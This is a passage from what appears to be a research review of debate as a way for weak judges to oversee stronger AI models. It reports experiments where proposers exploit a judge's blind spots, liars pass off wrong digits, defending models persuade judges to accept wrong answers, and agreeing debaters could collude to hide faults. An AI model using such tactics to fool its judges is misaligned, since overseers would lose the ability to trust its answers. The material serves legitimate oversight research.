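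The players were untrained and chose each pixel with a search that tried 10,000 continuations and consulted the judge directly. The liar could try all nine wrong digits on each image, and won if any of them succeeded. Even so, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, and won whenever the judge's guess was wrong, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

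The lies that worked mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. For example, a player could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 because the rules let players reveal only pixels on the pen stroke. The honest player couldn't expose the lie by showing the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink, and no amount of search would have changed that.

Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from having an opponent. A 2026 redesign of the experiment compares debate with direct optimisation, which has no critic. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four. In direct optimisation, the proposer picks the class and the four cells that together score highest with the judge. In debate, the proposer picks a class and two cells, and the critic then picks two more to make the judge doubt that class. With a frozen judge,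 the experimenters could calculate perfect play for both sides by checking every possible choice.

They used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They also altered a copy of each set to remove simple statistical differences between the classes. The table gives proposer accuracy with the frozen judge. For comparison, it includes a method with no players, which averages the judge's scores over all 58,905 ways to choose four cells and picks the highest-scoring class.

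| Images | Proposer alone | Proposer and critic | Average over all choices of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Digits, altered | 72.0% | 93.0% | 94.7% |
| Clothing | 72.6% | 79.5% | 79.4% |
| Clothing, altered | 50.6% | 73.3% | 72.5% |
| Photographs | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Photographs, altered | 31.5% | 40.3% | 44.4% |

The critic raised accuracy by 5 to 23 points, but the judge could do about as well by averaging over random evidence. The experimenters conclude that the critic helped mostly by restraining the proposer. A few unusual combinations of cells fool the judge completely. A proposer working alone will find them, but a critic that controls half the cells makes them hard to reach.

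The experimenters varied the players' strength by having them choose at random among their k best moves, with a smaller k for a stronger player. When the proposer worked alone, its accuracy fell on all six sets as it became stronger, by 3 to 23 points. With a critic of equal strength, accuracy stayed within a few points of the average over random evidence. Strengthening only the critic made the proposer slightly more accurate on all six sets when each player had one turn, while the judge became less accurate. So a stronger critic helped the proposer here, but a weaker one already provided most of the benefit.

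### When the judge learns how the players choose

The frozen judge had learned from random cells, so it treated deliberately chosen evidence as if it were random. The experimenters also trained judges on images from the games with their true labels, which let each judge learn how far to trust the evidence. The critic's advantage then disappeared. When the judge could see the proposer's claim, a proposer working alone was right on 94.4 per cent of the digits, compared with 93.4 to 94.1 per cent when it faced a critic. On the altered clothing, the figures were 75.5 per cent alone and 75.4 to 76.2 per cent with a critic. Splitting the same four cells over four alternating turns lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points, which the experimenters couldn't explain.

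These ranges cover three scoring rules. In the simplest, the critic only tries to lower the judge's score for the proposer's class. The symmetric rule is more demanding for the critic, which must name its own class right after the proposer and is rewarded according to the difference between the two scores. But if both name the same class, the difference is zero whatever they reveal, and neither has a reason to show the judge anything useful. When the judge couldn't see the players' claims, the judge's accuracy on digits fell to about 58 per cent under this rule, even though the proposer was right about 90 per cent of the time. The experimenters propose that the critic name its class only after all the cells are visible, which removes the problem.

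They argue that if debate helps only an untrained judge, it isn't working for the reason given in complexity theory, where the judge is limited but never fooled. This seems right as far as the theory goes. But developers who use debate won't have true labels to train a judge on, so debate would still be useful if it only made the judge's weaknesses harder to exploit. The image results don't show a judge reaching answers that it couldn't have reached by averaging.

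Images may also be a poor place to look for that. The experimenters point out that four random cells usually give some information about what a picture shows, whereas random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it. Their judge was limited mainly by what it could see, and the players couldn't reason for it. When the players could attach a one-bit symbol to each cell as a minimal form of argument, accuracy hardly changed, and the proposer mostly used the symbols to repeat its claim. The experimenters expect arguments to matter more when the judge can see everything but can't work out what follows from it.

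### When the judge gains from a critique

In code and logic tasks, the judge can read the whole problem and answer, so the critic can only contribute reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. It used five pairs of models, with the stronger model as both proposer and critic and the weaker one as judge. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's answer. The study measured only the judge's verdicts and didn't train any models.

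Their measure is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the label "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines precision, the share of answers given the label that deserve it, with recall, the share of answers deserving the label that receive it. If 60.8 per cent of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

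A judge who read a debate scored 14 to 16 points higher on three of the five pairings than a judge who read the proposer's answer and its one-sided defence. The other two pairings showed no measurable difference. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong answers. Where debate helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed.

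*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the two of five pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was hardly better than the judge, or slightly worse. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage doesn't explain why debate helped in some and not others.

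The researchers reviewed samples of the judge's correct verdicts for signs that it had worked something out for itself. In the three pairings that gained, it did so at least 88 per cent of the time, whether it read a full debate or only a defence. In the other two, it did so less often when a critic was present. The rate fell from 82 to 31 per cent for gpt-oss-20B and from 67 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge. A critique may lead a weak judge to stop checking for itself.

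Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether failing only one would be enough to prevent a gain. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the pattern. The size of the gain also depended on the prompt's wording. With a simpler prompt, the stronger Qwen pairing's gain on code fell from 14 points to 7.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings on mathematics problems and tested shorter versions of each format. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for each.

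| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Answer alone | Answer and defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
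| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

One critique did about as well as a full debate in nearly every row. The judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 per cent of cases in the pairings that gained on code and puzzles. A single critique is therefore the better choice for labelling answers, since it takes less computation. The researchers don't claim that later speeches would be useless in training, where a proposer might need them to answer a false critique.

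In the mathematics rows, letting the proposer defend its answer made the judge much worse, because the proposer persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers. For gpt-oss, debate beats that baseline but not a judge who reads the answer alone. Direct optimisation also uses the answer alone, J(a) in the notation of the game. Compared with having the judge read only the answer, the critic clearly helped in four of the eight rows, all with the three most capable pairings.

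### A critic that can agree

A commenter questioned whether macro-F1 favoured debate, since it penalises judges who accept most answers, and judges accept more answers when they hear only a defence. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose with debate, by 11 points on both sets of puzzle pairings and by 8 points for the stronger Qwen pairing on code. They also calculated that random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would score only about one point apart in the two formats, so the bias explains very little of the gain.

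The same commenter objected that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the set-up is closer to an elaborate grader. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their game isn't adversarial. This limits how far their results apply to the game in this report, because the judge may get much of its information from which side the critic takes. In the pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, as we would expect if the judge mostly copied the critic.

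The judge also did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss it fell from 0.90 to 0.56. Critics are more often wrong on hard questions, which would lower the judge's score anyway, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. This seems to conflict with the finding that the same Qwen judge nearly always checked for itself, but that finding came only from correct verdicts, and a judge can go through the steps of checking and still accept the critic's conclusion.

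A judge that copies the critic would be useless in the zero-sum game. Suppose the critic assesses 85 per cent of answers correctly when it can say what it thinks. A judge that adopts its view will then be right 85 per cent of the time too. But if the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects the answer, it will object to everything, the judge will reject everything, and a correct answer will earn no more than a wrong one. The proposer can learn only if the judge responds to the content of the objection, because the critic now objects whether or not the answer is correct. The critics in Arcadia Alignment's experiment were closer to this critic that always objects, because their instructions forbade them to concede.

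Elasky and colleagues suggest a reward that still lets the critic agree. Players who disagree would compete as usual, while players who agree would earn nothing, or both lose if they are both wrong. But without an answer key, only the judge can say whether they are wrong, so two players who agree on a faulty answer would both have a reason to hide the fault.

### People and models as judges

If a judge has to weigh the content of a critique, it matters whether people do this better than weak models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5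 defended the statements assigned to them in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The human experiments had 507 participants across five set-ups, and about half started with a false general belief about the subject.

People who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, while those who questioned a single adviser, who might be defending either statement, went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate group started 10 points lower, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The groups' final scores differ by 9 points, and 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Among people who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the discussion, 74 per cent were right, compared with 61 per cent of everyone who had read a debate on the question they were judging.

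Results for model judges varied widely. The table shows those that judged without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, ended up near chance, so reading both sides seems to have undone most of the benefit of its prior knowledge. The larger models started with far more knowledge than the human participants, which left less room for improvement. Their debater may also have had little more knowledge of the question than they did, as in the two pairings where the judges didn't gain.

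To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues told models to hold a true or a false general belief before judging. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, but made little difference to the other three large models. When told to hold the false belief, Gemini improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. These low scores are weak evidence that the models can't follow the argument, because a model that keeps a false belief it was told to hold may be following instructions.

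Combining human judges' verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's verdicts and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Discussion among the judges didn't improve it further. For panels of identical models, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, and adding judges didn't help. The model results matter for training because most of the judges would be models. However, the experiment has no proposer that chooses its own answer, and neither the debaters nor the judges were trained, so it measures only whether a judge can use a debate between two assigned sides.

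### Why light selection can hide a weak critic

The case that a merely competent critic is enough rests mostly on experiments with little optimisation. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten draws and 2.0 for twenty, the most that Arcadia Alignment used. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 draws in their study of reward models, which gives 10.0. The researchers at Arcadia Alignment argue that their selection was strong enough to matter, because it raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points and sometimes lowered its accuracy when there was no critic. But they barely reached the point where a proposer starts to exploit a judge helped by a critic, as only a few of their accuracy curves were just beginning to fall.

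The earlier pool of 100 answers has 60 correct answers, 35 plainly wrong ones and 5 errors that the judge finds more convincing than the truth. Suppose a competent critic exposes 4 of the 5 convincing errors and an ideal critic exposes all of them.

| Draws, n | Accuracy with no critic | With the competent critic | With the ideal critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | over 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | over 99% |
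| 500 | 0% | 1% | over 99% |

With ten draws, the competent critic provides three quarters of the possible gain, and an experiment with 28 questions would have difficulty detecting the missing quarter. With 500 draws, it provides almost none. The critic misses only one rare error, but a proposer that takes enough draws will find it. The critic's blind spots then determine the outcome, much as the judge's did without a critic.

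Training makes this worse, but selecting answers from a fixed pool can't show that effect. Arcadia Alignment's 50 answers already existed before the critic wrote anything, so the proposer couldn't learn to write answers whose faults this critic overlooks. It also couldn't discover a trick on one question and reuse it on others, as the researchers acknowledge. The fixed critic that Wu and colleagues used for programs found fewer real errors as training went on. To test whether a stronger critic is worth using, Arcadia Alignment suggests choosing harder questions or optimising the proposer much further, until it starts to exploit the judge despite an ordinary critic.
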